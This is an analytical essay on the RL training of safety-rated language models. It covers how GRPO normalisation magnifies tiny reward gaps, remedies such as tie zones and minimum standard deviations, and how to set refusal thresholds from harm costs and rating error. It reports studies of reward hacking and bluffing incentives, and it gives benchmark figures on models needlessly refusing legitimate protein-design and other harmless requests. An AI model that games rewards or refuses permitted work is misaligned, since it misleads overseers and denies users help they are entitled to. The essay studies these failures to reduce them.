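A heavier penalty helps only partly. If β were raised to 0.43, a 0.3 gap would only double the odds, and a gap of 1.25 would still multiply them by 18. But the heavier penalty would also limit every other improvement, including those the developer wants. In practice, training often stops before the policy reaches the optimum, so the result also depends on how each update uses the rewards.

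### Dividing by the group's spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each response's advantage determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54. Their average is 0.51 and their standard deviation is 0.0173, so GRPO gives the last response an advantage of 0.03 / 0.0173 = 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73, which produces the same advantages. If the reward were 4 minus the harm rating, GRPO would train the policy equally strongly on four almost equally harmful responses and on a group of three extremely harmful responses and one harmless one.

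*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage can exceed the square root of one less than the group size. For four responses the limit is 1.73, and a lead of 0.04 can be enough to reach it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the gap.

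The division also weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model. For a single prompt, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying β by that standard deviation. In the first group, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.0017.

There are good reasons to normalise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that normalising lowers the variance of the updates and makes training more stable. Lambert adds that a group with little variation may come from a very hard problem on which only one response succeeded, which is a valuable example. The amplification is also limited when rewards are 0 or 1, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, whereas continuous rewards have no such lower limit.

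### Evidence for and against the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a response's true value plus noise. When the noise is larger than the real differences within a group, most of the normalised signal is noise. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Bradley-Terry-style reward with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers judged by GPT-4o, from 48.74% to 52.57%, but made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

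*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum squared error in GRPO's estimate of the right update is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. The two groups above have variances of 0.0003 and 3. If these were the true variances and the rewards were equally noisy, the minimum error would be 10,000 times larger for the first group.

Averaged ratings can cause the same trouble. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for a recommendation depended on how many people had named the item. A difference of one vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as a difference of all 40. In one run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The researchers call this a worst case, since a different model trained normally once they controlled the length of its output.

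Small reward differences may also encourage a model to bluff on tasks it cannot do. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers tasks on which a valid attempt earns slightly more than not attempting. If all the attempts in a group are valid, training turns this small difference into a large push towards attempting tasks.

For image generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the problem "illusory advantage". Their reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO magnified the gaps. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. The researchers replaced each image's score with the share of other images in its group that it beat, which reduced the problem and improved results on their own benchmark by 5.84%. Win rates may make the order more reliable, but they discard the size of the differences. Four images in a consistent order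 would receive win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whether they were almost identical or very different.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hurt training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The model produced the correct format 76.33% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, and never when trained without the division. Such comparisons also reflect a change in step size. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one response in a group of eight succeeds, so training takes smaller steps.

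### Rounding rewards and treating small gaps as ties

The table compares possible remedies on three invented groups, using the MID of 1.25. It shows the advantage of the highest-scored response.

| Treatment | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.64 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| No division | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Round to multiples of 1.25, then GRPO | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
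| Treat gaps below 1.25 as ties, then GRPO | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| GRPO with a minimum standard deviation of 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.73 |

Rounding works for the first group but not the second, because 0.60 and 0.64 are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary at 0.625. If rewards are spread evenly, a gap of 0.3 has a 24% chance of crossing a boundary and becoming 1.25 and a 76% chance of becoming zero, so the average gap is still 0.3. Over many prompts, rounding to fixed levels therefore does not remove the incentive to add a trivial feature that consistently earns a little more.

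*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups the rewards for each prompt instead of using fixed levels. The paper shows that high accuracy on benchmarks does not rule out spurious gaps, because a reward model that always ranks better responses above worse ones can still give different scores to equally good responses. In one example, the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, and a leading reward model scored two correct answers −1.3 and −19.3, and a wrong one −18.8.

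Their method runs the reward model several times with small random changes to estimate the uncertainty of each score. It clusters responses whose rewards probably differ by less than a tolerance Δ, then replaces each reward with its cluster's rank. A developer could set Δ to the MID in reward units. But the method separates responses when their scores are too uncertain to show that the difference is small. If the measured gap is 0.3 with a standard error of 1.2, the probability that the real gap is below a Δ of 1.25 is only 69%. The researchers usually require 80%, so the two responses could not share a cluster, and a doubtful gap would become at least one full rank.

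Viswanathan and colleagues tested clustering with reward models that mostly rewarded following instructions but also slightly favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw rewards hedged more and more and became worse at the task. Clustering limited both effects. In a larger test with GRPO, four existing reward models and three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following, clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They count none of the others as significantly worse, although one average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a single run failed. Splitting the rewards at the median was a poor substitute, and for one reward model it cut the share of better responses that clearly outscored worse ones from 99% to 68%.

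*Echo-N1* (2025) also found that discrete rewards outperformed continuous ones in empathetic dialogue and that they delayed reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without giving better answers. Neither project tested rewards for harmfulness.

A tie zone ignores gaps below the threshold wherever they fall on the scale. However, two responses that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and an MID of 1.25, the first two responses tie and so do the last two, but the first and third do not. Rounded scores cannot express all three results, so the developer has to compare responses in pairs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) does this for moral arguments, using a model that allows for ties to estimate each argument's strength. It then leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would magnify any remaining differences.

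*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the effect of a tie zone on a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The zone raised average accuracy from 32.0% to 32.6%, but lowered the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts from 45.6% to 44.0%. Softening the edges of the zone raised the two figures to 33.2% and 46.6%. These differences are small. The researchers also applied the zone to normalised scores, so the reward gap that counted as a tie could vary between groups.

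### Setting a minimum standard deviation

Many developers already set a minimum standard deviation, but only to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. *StructReward* (2026) skips groups with a standard deviation below 0.0001, and *OR Else* (2026) raises smaller values to that level. The first group in the table has a standard deviation 173 times larger, so neither rule would affect it. *StructReward* also limits advantages to between −3 and 3, but no advantage can exceed 2.65 in its groups of eight, so this limit never applies.

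A developer could base the minimum on the MID instead. If one response in a group of four differs from three identical ones by 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.54. With that as the minimum, a lead of 0.04 gives an advantage of 0.06, and a lead of 1.25 or more gives the full 1.73. The advantage rises steadily between those two leads. The developer would need to recalculate the minimum for other group sizes.

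Using a constant divisor seems the simplest way to build an MID into GRPO, but the policy still responds to small gaps, only more slowly. With a β of 0.1 and a constant divisor of 0.54, the optimal policy would still multiply the odds of the higher-reward response by about 250 for a gap of 0.3. The developer would also need to raise β or stop training early.

Some developers normalise by a single standard deviation for the whole batch of prompts. Lambert reports that the developers of the reasoning models Magistral and MiMo normalise losses or advantages this way. This keeps a group with tiny reward gaps from counting as much as one with large gaps, but it makes the scale depend on the other prompts in the batch. In *Many Right Answers*, the batch scale kept training stable, although dividing by each group's own spread worked better for the smaller model.

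### Weighting by reward uncertainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give less weight to rewards that the reward model cannot predict precisely. They subtract the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate how much of it is real (S²), then calculate:

Advantage = [S² / (S² + N²)] × (reward − group average) / S

N² is the noise variance of the individual reward. In the paper's example, a wordy response that is hard to judge receives a reward of 20 and a good one receives 8, with a group average of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the wordy response an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15, so it discourages the good response. The weighting would bring the wordy response's advantage close to zero.

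Pan and colleagues used this method to train a reward model to predict the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested it on the half of the responses for which its predictions were least uncertain. Its predictions explained 98.5% of the variance in severity, compared with 95.5% for the best alternative. That supports using its uncertainty estimates to find reliable rewards. Pan and colleagues write in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments cover only reward prediction, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

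Uncertainty weighting also can't replace the MID, because it adjusts for how noisy a difference is rather than how important it is. If each reward in the first group had a noise standard deviation of 0.03, the weighting would almost eliminate the 0.04 lead. If the noise were 0.001, the lead would keep nearly its full advantage of 1.73, though it would be no more important. A developer would need to combine the weighting with a minimum standard deviation based on the MID.

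*BiasGRPO* (2026) used a safety-related reward to train policies to reduce social bias, with responses in groups of four. It used ordinary normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and describes this as a source of stability. Its results do not show whether the division helped, because it compared GRPO with other training methods and not with versions of GRPO that treat small reward differences differently.

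### What flattening small differences costs

Small reward differences can lead a model towards large improvements. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with full instructions 50% of the time, with instructions that lack one minor step 30% of the time, and safely 20% of the time. If each kind of answer gets a different reward, there is a 7% chance that all four answers in a group get the same reward, which teaches the model nothing. Giving the first two kinds the same reward raises that chance to 41%. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) proves that merging reward levels can never make such groups less likely. If the model did not yet write any safe answers, merging the first two levels would leave it nothing to learn from in any group.

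*PAPO* (2026) shows that coarse rewards can lose much of the training signal. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with only right-or-wrong rewards, the share of responses that gave it no training signal rose from about 40% to 69%, while its accuracy levelled off. *TSPO* (2026) describes the same problem in search tasks, where near misses receive no more reward than complete failures. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discrete rewards may slow learning.

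A strict tie zone also makes the advantage jump at its edges. With ordinary GRPO, a response that leads three equal ones by 1.24 has an advantage of 0, and one that leads by 1.26 has an advantage of 1.73. A model could gain the full reward for a tiny change near the edge and nothing for a larger one elsewhere. Softer edges reduce the jump, but gaps just above the MID then count for very little.

Both objections apply much less to a minimum standard deviation, which shrinks the effect of small gaps but keeps their direction. Still, a series of small improvements does not always lead to a good answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can stall near mediocre outputs, and for longer when the model represents those outputs very differently from the best ones. A model rewarded for leaving one step out of dangerous instructions might learn to write slightly incomplete instructions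 instead of a safe answer.

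## Setting the point at which a model refuses

The MID doesn't determine where to set a refusal threshold, because it is a difference between two scores rather than a point on the scale. Two responses can differ by the MID even when a system should give both or refuse both. To choose a threshold, the developer needs to know how much harm is acceptable, how often the ratings are wrong, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

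### Acceptable states in medicine

Medical researchers have a separate concept, the patient acceptable symptom state, for a point on the scale. In *Evaluation of the Patient Acceptable Symptom State in a pooled analysis*, Dougados, Moore and colleagues (2007) describe it as an absolute threshold beyond which patients consider themselves well.

A patient can improve a lot without reaching that threshold. Cronström, Ingelsrud and colleagues studied people with knee or hip arthritis in a digital exercise and education programme (*Interpretation threshold values for patient-reported outcomes*, 2023). At three months, 80% of the 4,383 people with knee arthritis reported an important improvement in pain, but only 43% called their current state satisfactory. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the smallest important change was 1 point and the acceptable level was 3. Someone whose pain fell from 8 to 6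 would have improved by twice the smallest important change but still be well above the acceptable level.

The threshold needs its own anchor question. In a common wording, quoted in *Evaluating the Minimum Clinically Important Difference and Patient Acceptable Symptom State*, patients are told to take their activities, pain and impairment into account and then asked, "do you consider that your current state is satisfactory?" Researchers compare these answers with the patients' scores. One method sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of scores among patients who answer yes, and another sets it at the cut-off that gives 80% specificity. *Patient Acceptable Symptom State in Self-Report Questionnaires and Composite Clinical Disease Index* applies both to rheumatoid arthritis. Cronström and colleagues used the predictive method, adjusted for unequal numbers of yes and no answers.

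For harm ratings, a panel could read one response at a time, together with its prompt, and say whether it would be acceptable for the system to give that answer. Suppose the probability u that a panel member calls a response rated x unacceptable follows this invented curve:

ln [u / (1 − u)] = −5 + 2.5x

Half of the panel would object at a rating of 2, so 2 is the unacceptable level. About 27% would object at A's rating of 1.6 and 73% at B's rating of 2.4. The rating at which half the panel would object is a safer choice than the 75th percentile of ratings, which would fall if the developer added harmless responses to the study, even if nobody had changed their mind.

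Acceptability can also depend on what people are used to. Cronström and colleagues found that patients with more severe pain at the start accepted a worse state afterwards. They grouped patients by a separate pain measure, which avoids a statistical artefact common in studies of starting severity. *Patient acceptable symptom state and treatment failure threshold values* reports the same pattern among 14,607 people. A panel that reads mostly severely harmful responses might similarly become more tolerant, so a safety team should mix mild and severe responses in random order.

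### Deriving the threshold from costs

If the ratings had no error, the system could refuse everything at or above 2. Because they do have error, the system will sometimes give an unacceptable answer and sometimes refuse an acceptable one. Let p be the probability that a response's real severity is at least 2. On average, answering costs p times the cost of a harmful answer, and refusing costs (1 − p) times the cost of a needless refusal. Refusing is cheaper when:

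p > cost of needless refusal / (cost of needless refusal + cost of harmful answer)

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when the probability that its answer would be harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

The next step is to turn that probability into a rating. With five raters, the SEM (the typical error in their average) is 0.38 in the running example. Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution and that, before anyone grades the response, every severity from 0 to 4 is equally likely (a flat prior). Then:

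p ≈ Φ((observed rating − 2) / 0.38)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. It equals 10% at −1.28, so the system should refuse when the observed rating is at least 2 − 1.28 × 0.38, or about 1.5. Response A, rated 1.6, has a 15% chance of being unacceptable, and Response B has an 85% chance. The system should withhold both, even though Response A's rating is below the unacceptable level.

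The threshold depends on both the costs and the number of raters:

| Cost of a harmful answer, in needless refusals | One rater | Five raters | Twenty raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 99 | Refuse everything | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Noise in the ratings doesn't change the refusal threshold when giving an unacceptable response is as bad as refusing an acceptable one, but when the unacceptable response is worse, noisier ratings require a wider safety margin. If it is 99 times as bad and there is only one rater, even a response rated 0 has nearly a 2% chance of being unacceptable, which is more than the 1% the rule allows. Better ratings would let the model answer many more requests at the same level of caution.

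The flat prior implies that half of all responses are unacceptable, which is far too many for ordinary traffic. A more realistic assumption is that responses become steadily rarer as severity rises. If the decline is exponential and a share s of responses is unacceptable, the threshold goes up by about SEM² × ln((1 − s) / s) / 2. With a cost ratio of 9, the thresholds are:

| Share of responses that are unacceptable | One rater | Five raters | Twenty raters |
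|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

A high harm rating is more likely to be a mistake when harm is rare. This effect is large with one rater and very small with twenty. If a developer sets the refusal threshold using noisy ratings of adversarial prompts, the model will therefore refuse too often in ordinary use, where harm is rarer.

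Nobody can determine from the data how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. A developer could ask a panel how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and publish the figure. The rule also treats every unacceptable answer as equally bad. If an answer rated 4 would do far more damage than one rated 2, the developer should add up the expected harm at each rating instead of using a single probability.

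### What the MID can still contribute

The MID is a rough guide to how far a threshold should move before the change is worth making. If a developer lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4, the worst answers the system allows are not importantly milder than before, which is a good reason not to retune the threshold after every small fluctuation in test results. But a new estimate of costs can justify a change smaller than the MID. Raising the cost ratio from 9 to 99 lowers the five-rater threshold by only 0.4, half the MID, and the developer would still want that change. Even a reduction of 0.1 could cause many more refusals in a system that writes millions of responses.

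The MID is more useful for setting the width of a review zone. A zone 0.8 wide, centred on the threshold, runs from 1.1 to 1.9. Ratings inside it differ by no more than the MID, so it would be hard to justify answering at one and refusing at another without a closer look. Under the flat prior, the probability of unacceptable harm rises from about 1% at the bottom of the zone to 40% at the top. Response A would go to review, and Response B would be refused outright. In a live system, a slower and more accurate model could do the review, since people cannot check answers while users wait.

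### Harm in the prompt and harm in the response

Live systems also rely on models for the first grade, which can cover the prompt, the response or both. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, compared prompt grades with response grades. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, at four levels from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). The researchers sent each prompt to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters off. Annotators then graded the prompts and responses independently on the same scale.

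The response was less severe than the prompt in 61.0% of pairs, equally severe in 35.8% and more severe in 3.2%. Most of the equal pairs (364 of 447) were safe prompts with safe responses. Of the 854 harmful prompts, 89.3% received a less severe response. Of the 141 responses that contained some harm, 95 were at the low level, 39 at medium and 7 at high. Sexual prompts were the most likely to receive a response with the same type of harm, at 24.9%, compared with 7.3% to 11.3% for the other categories.

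Of the 40 responses that were more severe than their prompts, 32 followed a safe prompt. One user wrote that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the model explained how it crushed fingers, which raised the violence grade from 0 to 2. Another user listed some bondage equipment, and the model's advice on using it safely raised the sexual content grade from 2 to 3. These grades partly measure how explicit or detailed a text is. A threshold at 2 would block both the historical explanation and the useful safety advice, so a developer should ask a panel what is acceptable instead of relying on the names of the levels.

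Model graders did much worse on responses than on prompts. In the table, macro F1 combines precision and recall, averaged across the four severity levels. The precision and recall columns count anything above 0 as harmful.

| Grader | Text graded | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompts | 0.745 | 0.820 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5 | Responses | 0.356 | 0.231 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Prompts | 0.655 | 0.769 | 0.863 |
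| DeepSeek V3.1 | Responses | 0.363 | 0.388 | 0.322 |

Much of GPT-5's drop in precision from prompts to responses is due to harmful labels being rarer in responses. Each text had a separate label for each of the four categories, and 17.1% of the prompt labels were harmful, but only 2.9% of the response labels were. GPT-5's false alarm rate was similar for both, at about 4% of the harmless prompt labels and 5% of the harmless response labels. But rarity can't explain why GPT-5 missed 52% of the harm in responses and only 8% of the harm in prompts.

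GPT-5 made 329 errors on responses: 233 false alarms, 76 misses and 20 cases in which it recognised harm but chose the wrong level. Educational, historical, fictional or similar framing accounted for 155 errors, including 63 of the misses. Another 143 were false alarms caused by alarming words in safe text, such as refusals or messages of support. Violence produced the most false alarms and sexual content the most misses. Adding graded examples to the instructions barely helped, raising macro F1 to 0.38 at best.

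Even a grader this weak can be worth using if harm is serious enough. About 23% of the response labels that GPT-5 flagged were really harmful, compared with 1.6% of those it passed. By the cost rule, refusing on a flag makes sense if a harmful answer is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless refusal, so the system should act on the flag at a ratio of 9 but not at a ratio of 3.

Grading only the prompt takes less work, but it misses harm that the model introduces. If the system reviewed a response whenever its prompt contained any harm, it would review 854 responses to find 109 harmful ones, a precision of 0.128. Its recall would be 0.773, because the other 32 harmful responses, 29 low-harm and 3 medium-harm, followed safe prompts. If only medium and high harm count as unacceptable, the same rule finds 43 of the 46 unacceptable responses, or 93%, but only 5% of the responses it reviews are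 unacceptable.

These figures would change in ordinary traffic. Safe prompts are much more common there than in this dataset, so they would probably account for a larger share of the harmful responses, and recall would fall. Hu and colleagues did not test a filter that grades responses in a live system, but they present their results as a reason to test one. They also ran six models on 600 public prompts, and between 3.5% (GPT-4.1) and 9.7% (Grok 4) of responses were more severe than the prompt. That comparison is weaker evidence because the GPT-5 grader supplied all the labels.

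### Partial answers

With a single cut-off, the system must give either a full answer or none. A partial answer, such as general information without operational details, can reduce the cost of both mistakes. Suppose a needless refusal costs 1 and a harmful answer costs 9, as before. A partial answer costs 0.2 if the full one would have been acceptable, because the user loses something, and 0.9 if it would not, because some harm remains. For Response A, with its 15% chance of being unacceptable, the expected costs are:

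- full answer: 1.31
- refusal: 0.85
- partial answer: 0.30

With these invented penalties, a full answer is best when the probability of unacceptable harm is below 2.4%, and a refusal is best when it is above 47%. In five-rater scores, the system would answer fully up to 1.25, answer partially from 1.25 to 1.97, and refuse above 1.97. These two thresholds replace the old one of 1.5, so some full answers just below 1.5 become partial answers, as do many refusals above it.

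OpenAI built a similar idea into the training of GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline case. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives, so a refusal that offers alternatives scores higher on helpfulness than a bare one.

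Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a response with a severe violation little or no reward, but it lets helpfulness compensate for a mild violation. A complete answer with a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.7, while a perfectly safe but partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets only 0.6. A developer who wanted a firm limit could set the safety score to 0 for any response with a harm rating at or above the unacceptable level.

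The researchers compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also compared two models that differed only in safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety when intent was unclear and raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were less severe.

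When the new models did fail, their responses were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so safety training may not explain the whole improvement.

The human evaluation is valuable because model graders can be very unreliable when judging responses. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy graded answers to 2,000 prompts from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). In the controlled comparison, the average rose from 2.51 to 2.57 (p < 0.001). That gain of 0.06 equals 0.08 on the scale used for Responses A and B, or a tenth of the invented MID. But the share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third, which the average alone does not show.

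A partial answer can fail to engage with the request, or it can contain dangerous material behind a warning. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, counts replies that steer the user to another topic as refusals for the first reason. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partially answered 64% of prompts about high-risk proteins. A test that counts only refusals would not distinguish these from full answers, and labelling them "partial" does not show whether the model left out the dangerous part.

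Other developers keep the refusal but soften it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the boundary between answering and refusing while steering refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions.

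### Needless refusals

Weidener and colleagues' benchmark measures how often models refuse legitimate scientific work. It has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set request the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (the "dual-use" prompts). In May 2026 the researchers ran each prompt five times on 19 models. Refusal rates for the harmless proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

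They summarised each model with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. J gives both rates equal weight, so it does not account for one kind of error being worse than the other or for harmful requests being rare. The last two columns below use the cost ratio of 9 for a set of 100 prompts, first with equal numbers of harmless and dual-use prompts, then with only one dual-use prompt. Both columns count every answer to a dual-use prompt as harmful.

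| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | J | Cost, half dual-use | Cost, 1% dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 84 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 17 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 38 | 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 448 | 9 |

Grok has the highest J, but Opus 4.6 has the lowest expected loss when half of the prompts are dual-use. When only 1% are dual-use, even Llama, which refuses almost nothing, has a lower expected loss than Opus 4.6. A service that screens suspicious requests and a laboratory assistant therefore need different refusal rates.

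Treating every dual-use answer as harmful is too strict, because those prompts still described legitimate research. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, Grok and all the Claude models refused every time, while Llama refused once in 75 attempts. If only these 15 prompts count as harmful, Grok costs less than Opus 4.6 with either mix.

The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is easier to judge. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100% and could not rise. On this benchmark, the stricter version is therefore worse however one weighs refusing a harmless prompt against answering a dual-use one. Weidener and colleagues caution that the refusals may come from filters around the model rather than the model itself.

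Comparisons between models confirm that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between rates of needless refusals and harmful answers. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

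Within one system, raising the refusal threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *RISA* (2026) varied the threshold of its own method and found that a higher one slightly reduced needless refusals but weakened protection against harmful prompts. The best threshold also differed between models. A developer can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only by making the system better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

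### Different thresholds for different harms

How serious each mistake is depends on the type of harm, which is a good reason to set separate thresholds. Anthropic already does this. For Claude Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. For Fable 5, it reported very low rates of needless refusal in the areas its general usage policy covers. Under the cost rule, cybersecurity has a higher cost ratio and therefore a lower threshold.

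The threshold should depend more on the ratio of the harm from a bad answer to the harm from a needless refusal than on the first harm alone. When someone is considering suicide, a bad answer could be fatal, but refusing to talk to them could be dangerous too. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention self-harm are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to hurt themselves, and that suicide prevention relies on staying connected. If a harmful answer is three times as bad as a needless refusal, the five-rater threshold is 1.7, compared with 1.1 for a category such as weapons with a ratio of 99. A better policy would separate the two decisions, so that the model withholds information about methods but continues the conversation.

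Rating errors also differ between categories. The three psychiatrists described earlier disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A larger SEM lowers the refusal threshold whenever allowing a harmful response is a worse mistake than refusing a safe one, so the system would refuse more often in these conversations, where refusal may do damage. In such a category, paying for better ratings would probably help more than adjusting the cut-off.

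The scale may also need different cut-offs for different categories of harm. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, human trafficking has no minor level, so a rule that permits minor harm would permit nothing in that category. OpenAI writes a separate policy for each category. For illegal behaviour, its researchers stopped judging what the user was asking for and instead judged whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A panel could use that test as an anchor for illegal behaviour, but it would make little sense for hateful language.

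Platforms also differ in how strict they want to be. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a moderation model to score risk from 0 to 100, with default cut-offs of 20 for strict platforms, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones. Moving the cut-off on an ordinary classifier worked less well. Qwen3Guard, a leading classifier, scored 19.2% lower on prompts under the loose standard than under the strict one, even after the researchers chose a new cut-off for each. An ordinary classifier estimates how likely a text is to break a rule, so it can score a mild insult as high as a death threat. A developer who wants an adjustable cut-off therefore needs a score that measures severity.

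Separate thresholds can treat groups of users unequally. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and an older Llama model refused a message from a user who was proud to be Jewish. A low threshold for hate could make such refusals more common while the average for the category still looked acceptable. Developers should measure needless refusals for each group as well as each category.

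Refusal rates can also differ widely within a category. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins and 84% of requests to design enzymes from them. A single threshold for biology would hide that difference, but every further division needs its own panel judgements, cost ratio and error estimate. A developer could begin with a few broad categories where mistakes have clearly different consequences, and split one only when its needless refusals or harmful answers are concentrated in one kind of request.
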